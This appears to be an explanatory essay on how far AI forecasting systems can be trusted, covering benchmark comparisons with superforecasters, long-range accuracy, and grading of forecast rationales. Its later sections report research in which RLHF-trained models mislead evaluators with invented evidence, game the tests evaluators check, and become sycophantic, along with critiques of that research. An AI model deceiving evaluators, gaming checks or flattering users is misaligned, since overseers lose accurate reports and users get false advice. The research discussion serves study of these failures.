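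The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large 41 percent of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test in some ways, because they often require judgment about one-off events.

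Metaculus runs a rival contest, FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes against the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that their lead in the summer round was 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. That lead and p-value imply a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really be about 6 points better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

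The questions are short-term. In the spring round, Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026 he thought they were close. He still compares their high placings in open tournaments to "exhibition results" (de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

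### What the scores measure

Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that ForecastBench's human scores all come from one round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals.

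The Forecasting Research Institute had already warned that its statistical adjustment for the two-year gap grows less reliable with time. It also said that its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. A reader of its earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, had complained of the opposite bias, against AI, because the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd of people. That objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

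Metaculus recruits professionals for each round, so its results don't depend on an old human baseline. In July, Good Judgment could still cite the professionals' large lead over the bots. Most of that lead has since disappeared in the 2026 rounds, which makes it more believable that bots can match professionals over short periods.

Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to dismiss. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone with a sports database or climate records has a good starting point for these questions. Good Judgment says its clients instead ask about new geopolitical situations with little data.

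Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems lean on market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been given. In a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and it wrote in one rationale that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. They also beat Polymarket on 16 Senate races in November 2026, with a Brier score of 0.086 against 0.101, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). That comparison used forecasts from the day before the election and included no AI system. About two-fifths of the lead came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52 percent chance and Polymarket gave him 43 percent.

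Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by simply repeating the market price. The benchmark shows most forecasters a price from ten days before the forecast is due. It showed the superforecasters prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." After adjusting for how hard the questions were, the benchmark turns a Brier score B into an index:

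Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50 percent scores about 50.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models scored about 16 points better when they saw the market price, but they would have done better still by copying it. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after correction for running 527 tests. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price the forecasters had seen, but these scores use the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and slightly more accurate. Against the older price, 204 of the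 273 entries on the published leaderboard score no better than copying it would.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and both did beat it on an ordinary significance test. Dominus thinks that test is fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. But the superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 resolved questions. About half of all the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so traders already considered those outcomes nearly certain.

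The institute told Dominus that systems in its main ranking can look up live prices, so the newer price is the right standard. It had also disclosed that the best systems saw the crowd's forecast, and it publishes a separate ranking of models that didn't. Dominus accepts this, and objects mainly to how other people quote the scores. A forecast close to the market price also doesn't prove that a system copied it, because a good forecaster will often agree with a good market. But the difference matters to the minister, because if no one is betting on her treaty, a system that does well mainly by adjusting market prices will have no price to start from.

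### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about the long run

A record on short-range questions would be most useful in disagreements about distant risks. Between June and October 2022, the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about threats to humanity, especially from AI, and four months of discussion barely changed either side's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). If the people who were more accurate on short-range questions had clustered on one side, that might have been a reason to believe that side.

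By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 forecasting questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that people's accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with their estimates of each long-run risk.

Short-run skill may still carry over to long-run questions. Nobody yet knows whose long-run estimates are right, so the institute compared people's short-run accuracy with the size of their estimates, and these can be uncorrelated even if skill carries over. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe by 2100 is 5 percent. Good forecasters all answer between 4 and 6 percent, while half of the bad ones answer 1 percent and the other half 9 percent. Skill carries over perfectly, but its correlation with the size of the estimate is zero because both groups average 5 percent.

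A strong correlation would have been ambiguous too. People who habitually expect nothing to change will score well over three quiet years, and will also give low estimates of catastrophe. Accuracy and optimism would then be correlated even if these people had no insight into either period. This is a real concern because individual participants in the tournament did not beat a rule that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

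The participants were also similar in skill. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, whereas a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Comparing good forecasters with each other makes any effect of skill hard to see. If short-run and long-run accuracy had a correlation of 0.5 among people in general, but skill varied half as much among participants, the correlation among participants would be about 0.28. It would fall to 0.14 if only a quarter of the variation in their scores on 38 questions reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck. With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations between −0.15 and 0.15 95 percent of the time.

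That problem will remain in 2030, when the next large set of questions resolves and the institute can compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over eight. Including the public sample would widen the range of skill, but it would also introduce other differences between the groups, such as how much effort they made.

### Forecasts that took decades to check

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts made at least ten years ahead, whose outcomes could be checked without waiting, but found little he could learn from. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and researchers usually had no simple prediction rule to compare the forecasts with, so even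 a correct forecast might have been an easy one.

Muehlhauser also notes that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the research that made superforecasters famous, looked one to six months ahead. An AI that matches superforecasters has therefore matched people whose long-range skill is mostly unknown.

The best exception is a small study that took until 2022 to finish. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions.

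On nuclear weapons, experts were more accurate than other well-educated forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. On borders, expertise made no significant difference (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast as they did on nuclear weapons. Experts therefore kept their early lead over longer periods on nuclear weapons, while everyone's accuracy declined faster on borders, where experts had no early lead. This is the closest thing to evidence that short-range skill carries over, but it covers only two subjects. It also suggests that a forecaster's record should come from the same kind of question as the one at hand.

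Failing to beat a no-change rule over three years, as in the persuasion tournament, is weak evidence of failure over longer periods, because so little changes in three years that there is hardly anything to predict. The nuclear forecasts illustrate this. A rule that always answers zero gets a Brier score equal to the share of events that happen. Over five years that share was 1 in 42, or 0.024, about the same as the experts' score of 0.02. Over 25 years it was 5 in 42, or 0.12, and Tetlock and colleagues report that the experts beat the rule by wide margins over both 10 and 25 years.

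Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's faults. The 1988 sample had 13 people, four of them experts, and the 1997 sample had 34. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The scale had steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. The researchers picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of being right. The five nuclear events all came from India, Pakistan and North Korea.

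A good record can also mislead because forecasters who underestimate the chance of a rare disaster score well until it happens. The nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11 percent, and the other forecasters put it at 18 percent. No country used one, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better).

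Over a century, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40 and 42 percent, so the experts' better record didn't help choose between them.

### Conditional questions and thin evidence

The minister also wants to know how the treaty's chances would change if she insisted on inspections. The institute found about a year ago that AI systems did worse on such conditional questions, but models have improved a great deal since. The researchers Alexander interviewed for his November 2026 essay expect gradual progress rather than a sudden jump. They would not guess whether AI is now better at these questions than an average smart person, but thought it still trailed top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a benchmark to measure how well AI now answers them.

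This evidence accumulates slowly because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10 percent chance, a developer needs about 1,000 questions to get 100 scored forecasts. The minister will either insist on inspections or not, so at most one of her two conditional forecasts can be scored.

A forecaster can use conditional forecasts to estimate the effect of a decision by holding other circumstances fixed. For example, it could compare treaties with and without inspections among rivals that were equally suspected of cheating, equally rich and so on. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many for a human team to work through but not for an AI system. Alexander mentions a company that already does something similar, though he knows of no study of how well it works. Most of the combinations will have no historical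 cases, so the system would have to rely on its general sense of how states behave, and its short-range record is only an indirect test of that sense.

Subject matter affects accuracy even on ordinary questions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four older models without web search on 150 questions from early 2025, 25 in each of six fields. GPT-5 was right on 84 percent of the geopolitical questions and 52 percent of those on sport. With only 25 questions per field, small differences could easily be luck, but this one is probably too large for that. It may not reflect a better understanding of geopolitics, because predicting no change may be right more often there than in sport.

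Some of the reported Brier scores look wrong. GPT-4.1 was right on 88 percent of the geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If a model gives its chosen answer at least a 50 percent chance, its score at that accuracy cannot exceed 0.34 (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1). The scoring probably sometimes treated a model's confidence in "no" as its probability of "yes".

When Karkar and Chopra added ten news excerpts to each question, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 40 to 68 percent on finance but fell from 64 to 44 percent on entertainment. In one case, a model had correctly predicted that applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, but it changed its answer to no after the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. In another, headlines about likely tariff rises led a model to predict that the rises would take effect by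 the deadline. Current systems search better, but they still depend more on whatever they happen to find when a subject has little coverage. The questions all resolved within months, so the study can't show whether such mistakes grow over longer periods.

Good forecasters have predicted AI progress badly even at short range. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. Alexander adds that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving any of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics,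 by the end of the year.

Some of the researchers he spoke to don't think AI progress is a special case. But forecasters who habitually stay close to base rates will go wrong in any field that is changing faster than it used to, and their error grows with the length of the forecast. The tournament's participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting machines to capture hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the real figure was about 10,000.

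### What would settle the matter

A good test would have the same forecasters answer many short-range and long-range questions, then check whether those who were most accurate on the short-range questions were also most accurate on the long-range ones. AI systems suit this test better than people do because each model can answer thousands of questions and researchers can include weak models as well as strong ones, which avoids the narrow range of skill in the persuasion tournament.

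Researchers might ask 100 systems 1,000 questions in several fields, requesting a probability for each of the next ten years, with no market prices to copy. They would rank the systems on the first few months and again after five and ten years, by how far each beat simple rules that predict no change or a continuing trend. Without that comparison, a system that always predicted calm could lead the early and later rankings. The questions would have to include many events that did happen, and start in several different years so that one election or war did not decide the result.

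A study needs about 85 independent forecasters to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between early and late accuracy, and about 30 to detect a correlation of 0.5. Systems built on the same few models are not independent, so a study of them would need more. If early accuracy did not predict later accuracy despite the wide range of skill, that would be strong evidence against relying on short records. A clear correlation across several fields would support relying on short records in similar fields, though the minister would still need separate evidence on conditional questions.

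Good Judgment has called for a contest with some of these features, in which public and private decision-makers would propose the questions and forecasters would update their answers on an open dashboard. Tetlock and colleagues want sceptics and optimists to state in advance how far each possible result would change their minds, because either side can explain away almost any finding afterwards.

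Testing whether short-range accuracy shows long-range judgment would take at least five years if researchers had to wait for new forecasts to resolve. Training models only on old text, as Forethought suggests, would be faster. If the text stopped at the end of 2016, researchers could now score both short-range and ten-year forecasts made from that date. The models would need to differ widely in skill, and the questions would have to come from documents of the time. The result would still describe only one decade.

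## Whether a convincing rationale means an accurate forecast

Until someone runs a test like that, the minister can't tell from a short record how much to trust a five-year forecast. But she can already read the two pages of reasons that came with it, and a developer can grade thousands of such rationales without waiting to see what happens. Reading or grading them is useful only if better rationales tend to accompany more accurate forecasts, and if that stays true once a model is trained to write rationales that get good grades.

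### What readers reward

Forecasting tournaments are a good place to check this, because each rationale comes with a probability that is later scored. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 55,463 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. They listed sixty reasoning patterns, called Explanation Quality Markers, and recorded in advance whether they expected each one to accompany better or worse forecasts. They expected better forecasts with "Statistical Reasoning", such as working out a base rate, and worse ones with "Simplification Bias", such as reducing a complicated situation to one cause.

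GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read each question, forecast and rationale and marked every pattern as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), at a cost of about $400 in total. The researchers then combined the marks into one score, using weights fitted to other forecasts whose results were known. To allow for differences in difficulty between questions, they measured accuracy by comparing each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the 11 forecasts before it.

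The checklist score had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy. The researchers could also compare the score with human opinion for 5,190 of the rationales, which other forecasters had rated for usefulness on a five-point scale. These raters knew the subject because they had already forecast the same questions.

| | Correlation with forecast accuracy | Chance that the higher-scoring of two forecasts is the more accurate |
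|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | 0.07 | 52% |
| Checklist score | 0.23 | 57% |

The last column is a rough conversion, ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes that scores and accuracy are normally distributed. Both figures are low partly because luck affects a single forecast so much.

The ratings correlated much more strongly with the length of the rationale than with accuracy. Length, measured as the square root of word count, had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings and −0.03 with accuracy. Raters were right to mark down gut feeling and give credit for concrete facts, but they gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a bad forecast after controlling for the other patterns.

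Random disagreement between raters does not explain the weak result. Two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.33, but each rationale had about 11 ratings on average. By a standard formula, the average scores from two panels of that size would have a correlation of about 0.85. The raters largely shared an idea of what a good rationale looked like, but it had little to do with accuracy.

However, this comparison doesn't show that a language model reads rationales better than people do. GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability, while the human raters saw only the text. The checklist's weights also came from 28,542 earlier forecasts with known results.

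Karvetski and colleagues then applied the checklist, with its old weights, to a second dataset of 42,809 rationales from a newer experiment, whose questions resolved in summer 2025. GPT-4o's training text ended in 2023, so it could not have remembered the answers. Readers rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts, and these ratings correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy (0.19) than the checklist did (0.16). Length was the best single predictor of the ratings. When the researchers averaged over at least ten rationales by the same person, the checklist had the stronger correlation, at 0.46 compared with 0.33 for the ratings.

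### A filter for weak forecasts

The checklist is better at finding bad forecasts than at finding excellent ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the tournament forecasts into nine equal groups by checklist score, accuracy relative to the crowd improved by 0.09 across the lowest three groups, but by only 0.01 across the middle three and 0.02 across the top three. This is probably because a reader can see from a rationale that its author ignored the base rate, but can't tell whether an author who considered everything weighed it correctly.

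This limits what the minister's office could gain by commissioning 1,000 memos and keeping the one with the highest checklist score. If accuracy rose steadily with the score, a correlation of 0.23 would make the winner about 0.75 standard deviations more accurate than average (0.23 × 3.24). The relationship is nearly flat at the top, so the office should expect less. It would do better to discard the worst third and choose among the rest by another measure, such as their writers' track records. In the tournament, a forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the checklist. The checklist is most useful for judging a new adviser with no record.

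The people who wrote these rationales did so before the checklist existed, so they weren't trying to score well on it. Someone who mentioned a base rate had usually looked one up. A model trained on the checklist might learn to mention base rates without looking them up, which would be a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. GPT-4o was given only the question, the forecast and the text, so a memo stating that nine of twelve comparable treaties lasted five years could earn full marks for statistical reasoning even if the treaties were badly chosen or invented. Karvetski and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations. They did not train a model on the checklist, so nobody knows how much of the correlation would remain after such training.

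### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on signals based on approval, then had people judge the models' answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote a computer program, which evaluators could run and had ten minutes to judge. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

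The researchers used three training signals. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The third, for programming, rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
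|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest programming tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first case, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, but afterwards it argued consistently and invented more believable evidence. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of. In one example, evaluators spotted the mistake in a clearly organised program that passed 58.3 percent of the full test set, but accepted a tangled one that passed 26.8 percent.

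Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs grew much less than under the other signals, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Training didn't reward the reading model for explaining its answers, so its arguments were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to answer that they weren't sure. An accurate adviser can therefore be hard to believe, which would be a problem for the minister too.

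These results were widely cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded good. The model in training saw a passage cut so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from it. It could therefore learn only to be persuasive, not to be right. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

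They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the new model but again withheld the text that had been missing, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from being able to read the full passage.

This is a strong objection to the reading results, but Chandna and colleagues corrected only the version that used general chatbot preferences. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so people might still accept many of the remaining wrong answers. About 30 percent of the programming problems were also cut short, but in an earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They also accept that training on human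 approval creates an incentive to mislead.

In a reply on the same page, the original team defends the missing passage as a realistic imitation of people who have no time to check long documents, and points out that common training software often cuts text short. Their paper had mentioned neither choice, and readers had assumed the set-up was standard practice.

The flawed experiment has little bearing on training with questions whose answers a grader can look up, but it's more relevant to the minister's treaty. No passage contains the answer to a question about the next five years, so the grader and the model are both in roughly the position that Wen and colleagues created. The resemblance is partial, because there is some evidence about the treaty and a forecaster can answer 60 percent instead of picking a side. A grader who can see that evidence is in a better position than one who sees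 only the argument.

### Grading each step of the research

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes DeepForecaster, a forecasting system trained with a grader of this kind. The grader, a language model called GLM-5.2, can compare the forecaster's reasoning with the evidence because it receives the forecaster's searches and their results, but it never receives the event's outcome.

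The forecaster starts from Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters. After following one line of inquiry, it writes its current probabilities, evidence and remaining questions in a notebook. The system then deletes the raw search results, and the forecaster continues from the notebook. Each of these stages gets its own grade under five headings:

- Search: whether the queries look for facts that could change the forecast, and stop when they no longer help.
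- Evidence: whether sources are reliable, recent and about the right event.
- Inference: whether the forecaster separates facts from assumptions and considers the main alternative.
- Probability: whether the number has a defensible basis and changes in proportion to new evidence.
- History: whether the notebook keeps conflicting evidence and adds nothing false.

Each heading has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points, so the maximum is 6. The grader's instructions forbid it to give credit for length or for the number of searches. The reward for a stage is:

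Reward = average of the five headings, each as a fraction of 6, if there is no serious violation
Reward = −1, if there is one

Suppose one stage of research on the treaty earns 5, 4, 3, 4 and 6 points out of a possible 30. Its reward is 22/30, or 0.73. If the forecaster invented an inspection report, the reward is −1 however good the rest is. A heavy penalty can deter violations even if the grader misses most of them. If an invented report would raise the reward from 0.5 to 0.8 when it goes unnoticed, inventing reports no longer raises the expected reward once the grader catches one in six (0.8 × 5/6 − 1 × 1/6 = 0.5).

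The developers first trained the model to imitate selected examples of research, which they checked for invented facts but not for correct forecasts. They then trained it on the rubric rewards for 680 questions, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO. GRPO compares the reward for each attempt with the rewards for other attempts at the same question, while PPO compares it with the reward predicted by a second model, which is trained at the same time.

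| Version | Brier score, ForecastBench (229 questions) | Brier score, Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained model with notebook | Not tested | 0.193 |
| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After imitation, then rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| After imitation, then rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| One grade per attempt, PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
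| One grade per attempt, GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Market price | Not reported | 0.134 |

The best evidence so far that grading a model's reasoning can improve its forecasts comes from ForecastBench, where rubric training with PPO lowered the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 even though the grader had no access to the outcomes. The trained model was also more reliable when it was confident. On Polymarket questions, all 26 of its forecasts with more than 90 percent confidence were right, while the untrained model was right on 77 percent of its forecasts with more than 80 percent confidence.

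The Polymarket result is less certain. The notebook accounts for 0.028 of the total improvement of 0.074, imitation for 0.031 and rubric training for 0.015. If two versions' scores on a question typically differ by about 0.15, the standard error on 126 questions is about 0.013, so a gain of 0.015 could be due to chance. By the same estimate, the ForecastBench gain is about four standard errors, though it would be weaker evidence if the set included similar questions with related answers. On a third benchmark, FutureX, rubric training with PPO did not improve on imitation, while rubric training with GRPO improved on it somewhat.

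The same rubric made one model worse. When the grader gave a single grade to a whole attempt, PPO raised the Polymarket Brier score from 0.221 to 0.238 and lowered accuracy from 70 to 65 percent. An attempt can include up to 200 searches and page visits, so it's hard to tell from one grade which of them helped. That can't be the full explanation, because GRPO did much better with a single grade. These models also lacked the notebook and the imitation training, so comparing them with DeepForecaster doesn't isolate the effect of grading each stage.

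The developers offer a mathematical argument for grading stages. Suppose a good search moves a well-founded forecast from 60 to 80 percent. The expected Brier loss falls from 0.24 to 0.16, so the search should earn a credit of 0.08. Judged only by the outcome, the search appears to gain 0.20 when the event happens and to lose 0.40 when it doesn't. These still average 0.08, but the average becomes clear only over many questions. A grader that awarded 0.08 every time would give the same average signal with far less noise. The proof assumes that the grades match the true change in expected accuracy, within a small error. Experiments are needed to test whether a rubric's grades do.

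Part of the gain may come from finding other people's forecasts. The rubric gives credit for basing a probability on a base rate, a market price or a breakdown into scenarios. In one published example, the GRPO version gave a 4 percent chance that the word "leprechaun" would be spoken in an episode of a television series. After finding that a main character was half leprechaun and that the price on Polymarket was high, it raised its forecast to 95 percent. The change was sensible and the forecast was correct, but there is no market price for the minister's treaty. Rubric training also made the model's written reasoning 14 to 24 percent longer, so some of the improvement may come from the extra length rather than from better reasoning.

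All the Polymarket questions resolved within about a day, and the ForecastBench questions within about two and a half weeks. A grader can apply the rubric to a five-year question immediately, which is its main attraction, but these results don't show that its grades predict accuracy on questions that take that long to resolve.

### When flawed reasoning gives the right answer

The developers graded the process because of what they found in a small study of leading AI models. They checked 150 attempts at 30 live Polymarket questions for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. The models picked the right outcome about as often in attempts with errors as in attempts without them.

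The developers conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning, so training on outcomes will often reward it. But the result could also mean that the errors they looked for don't matter much to accuracy. If so, a rubric that penalises those errors mainly teaches a model to write in a way the grader likes.

The study is too small to decide between these. Even if all 150 attempts were independent and half contained errors, the standard error of the difference would be about 7.5 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a real difference of ten points. It also scored only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50 percent, so it would miss errors that make a forecaster overconfident.

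The training results are some evidence for the developers' view. If the rubric measured only style, training on it should not have improved ForecastBench scores so much. But training changed several things at once, including how much the model wrote and how often it updated its notebook, so the improvement may not have come from fixing the errors.

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) separates the answer from the reasoning more systematically. Its benchmark has 345 questions that have already resolved. An AI forecaster receives a past date and can search only for articles published before it. For each question, other AI systems use later reports to reconstruct the events that led to the outcome. The forecaster then gets separate scores for its answer, for the share of its sources that also appear in the reconstruction, and for how many of the five most important events it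 identified.

Without search, models identified 5.1 percent of the key events when their answer was right and 4.7 percent when it was wrong, so their accounts of what would happen gave almost no indication of whether they were right. With search, 63.7 percent of their sources were relevant when they were right and 61.5 percent when they were wrong. When models also had to draw a diagram of causes and effects, the difference was larger, at 62.6 percent against 48.0 percent. Some of this larger difference may arise because easier questions could have both better coverage and more predictable answers.

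Models with search alone were right 68.8 percent of the time, while those that also drew causal diagrams were right 64.4 percent of the time. Chi and colleagues suggest that models find relevant evidence but then fail to turn it into a good probability. A reader who gives a forecast more credit because it includes a detailed causal diagram would be favoring forecasts that were, on average, slightly less accurate.

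Some right answers came from memory. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2 percent of the questions correctly, but after Chi and colleagues removed the questions that had opened before its training data ended, it answered only 52.7 percent of those left correctly. When the model remembered an answer, the reasons it gave were not how it reached that answer. A grader reading a plausible explanation would have trouble noticing the recall, and an outcome reward would encourage it.

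The reconstructed events are an imperfect standard. Human reviewers accepted only 68.3 percent of the 492 they checked and rejected 23 percent for factual errors, most often because the cited article did not support the event. Reconstruction from hindsight can also be unfair to good forecasters, because someone who sensibly gave a coup a 20 percent chance gets no credit for considering it if the coup never happened.

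### When grading the reasons helps

Grading a rationale works best when the grader can check it against something outside it. DeepForecaster's grader had the search results, while the reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading task had only the argument. For the treaty memo, a developer should keep the full record of searches and sources and give it to the grader with the finished text. A grader that sees only two polished pages will tend to reward what readers in the forecasting tournament rewarded, including length.

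A grader can check a rationale for false quotations and omitted evidence much better than it can check the probability. Training a model on those checks is fairly safe, because the easiest way to pass is usually to quote real reports and include the evidence. But if the model is trained on how well it justifies its probability, it may only learn to defend whatever number it chose more persuasively.

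The tournament results suggest that developers should use grades to reject poor work and resolved questions to choose among the rest. Developers could also update a checklist's weights as new forecasts resolve. If a pattern such as citing base rates stops predicting accuracy after training, the model has probably learned to imitate it, and developers should stop rewarding it. This safeguard works only for questions that resolve soon enough, so developers would catch a fake habit in one-month forecasts long before they could catch one that affects only five-year forecasts.

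Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of one model for the same amount of time and with the same length limit. They would train one with a full rubric, one with a rubric that covers only presentation, and one on outcomes. They would then measure Brier scores on new questions and ask people which forecasts they believed. If the full rubric improved accuracy no more than the presentation rubric did, its grades would be measuring style. If it improved accuracy but also made people more willing to believe the forecasts that scored badly, the minister would have a more accurate forecaster whose mistakes were harder to spot.

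## Human preference for confident and agreeable advice

In the forecasting tournament, readers gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, even though it was the strongest sign of a bad forecast. In other settings, people prefer confident advisers and advisers who agree with them. A model trained to please its readers can therefore learn to sound confident and agree with them regardless of the evidence.

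### How a rater's taste enters training

People's preferences enter RLHF through raters' choices between pairs of answers, and sometimes through users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's replies. If raters pick the agreeable answer slightly more often than its accuracy justifies, the reward model will score agreement slightly too high, even if nobody intended to reward it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training magnifies a small bias like this. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Suppose the minister writes that the rival would never leave the treaty, and she is wrong. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities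 so that they add up to 1. If the model agreed with her at a rate p before training, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every answer that corrects her, the new rate is:

p·e^(0.5β) / (p·e^(0.5β) + 1 − p)

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Model that agreed 50% of the time | Model that agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 98% | 36% |

Light optimisation hardly affects a model that is nearly certain of the facts, but it has a much larger effect when the model is undecided, as it was on the treaty.

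Shapira and colleagues show that strong optimisation can make a model more sycophantic if a few agreeing answers score extremely high, even when agreeing answers score worse on average. In their experiments, reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

### Why people trust confident advisers

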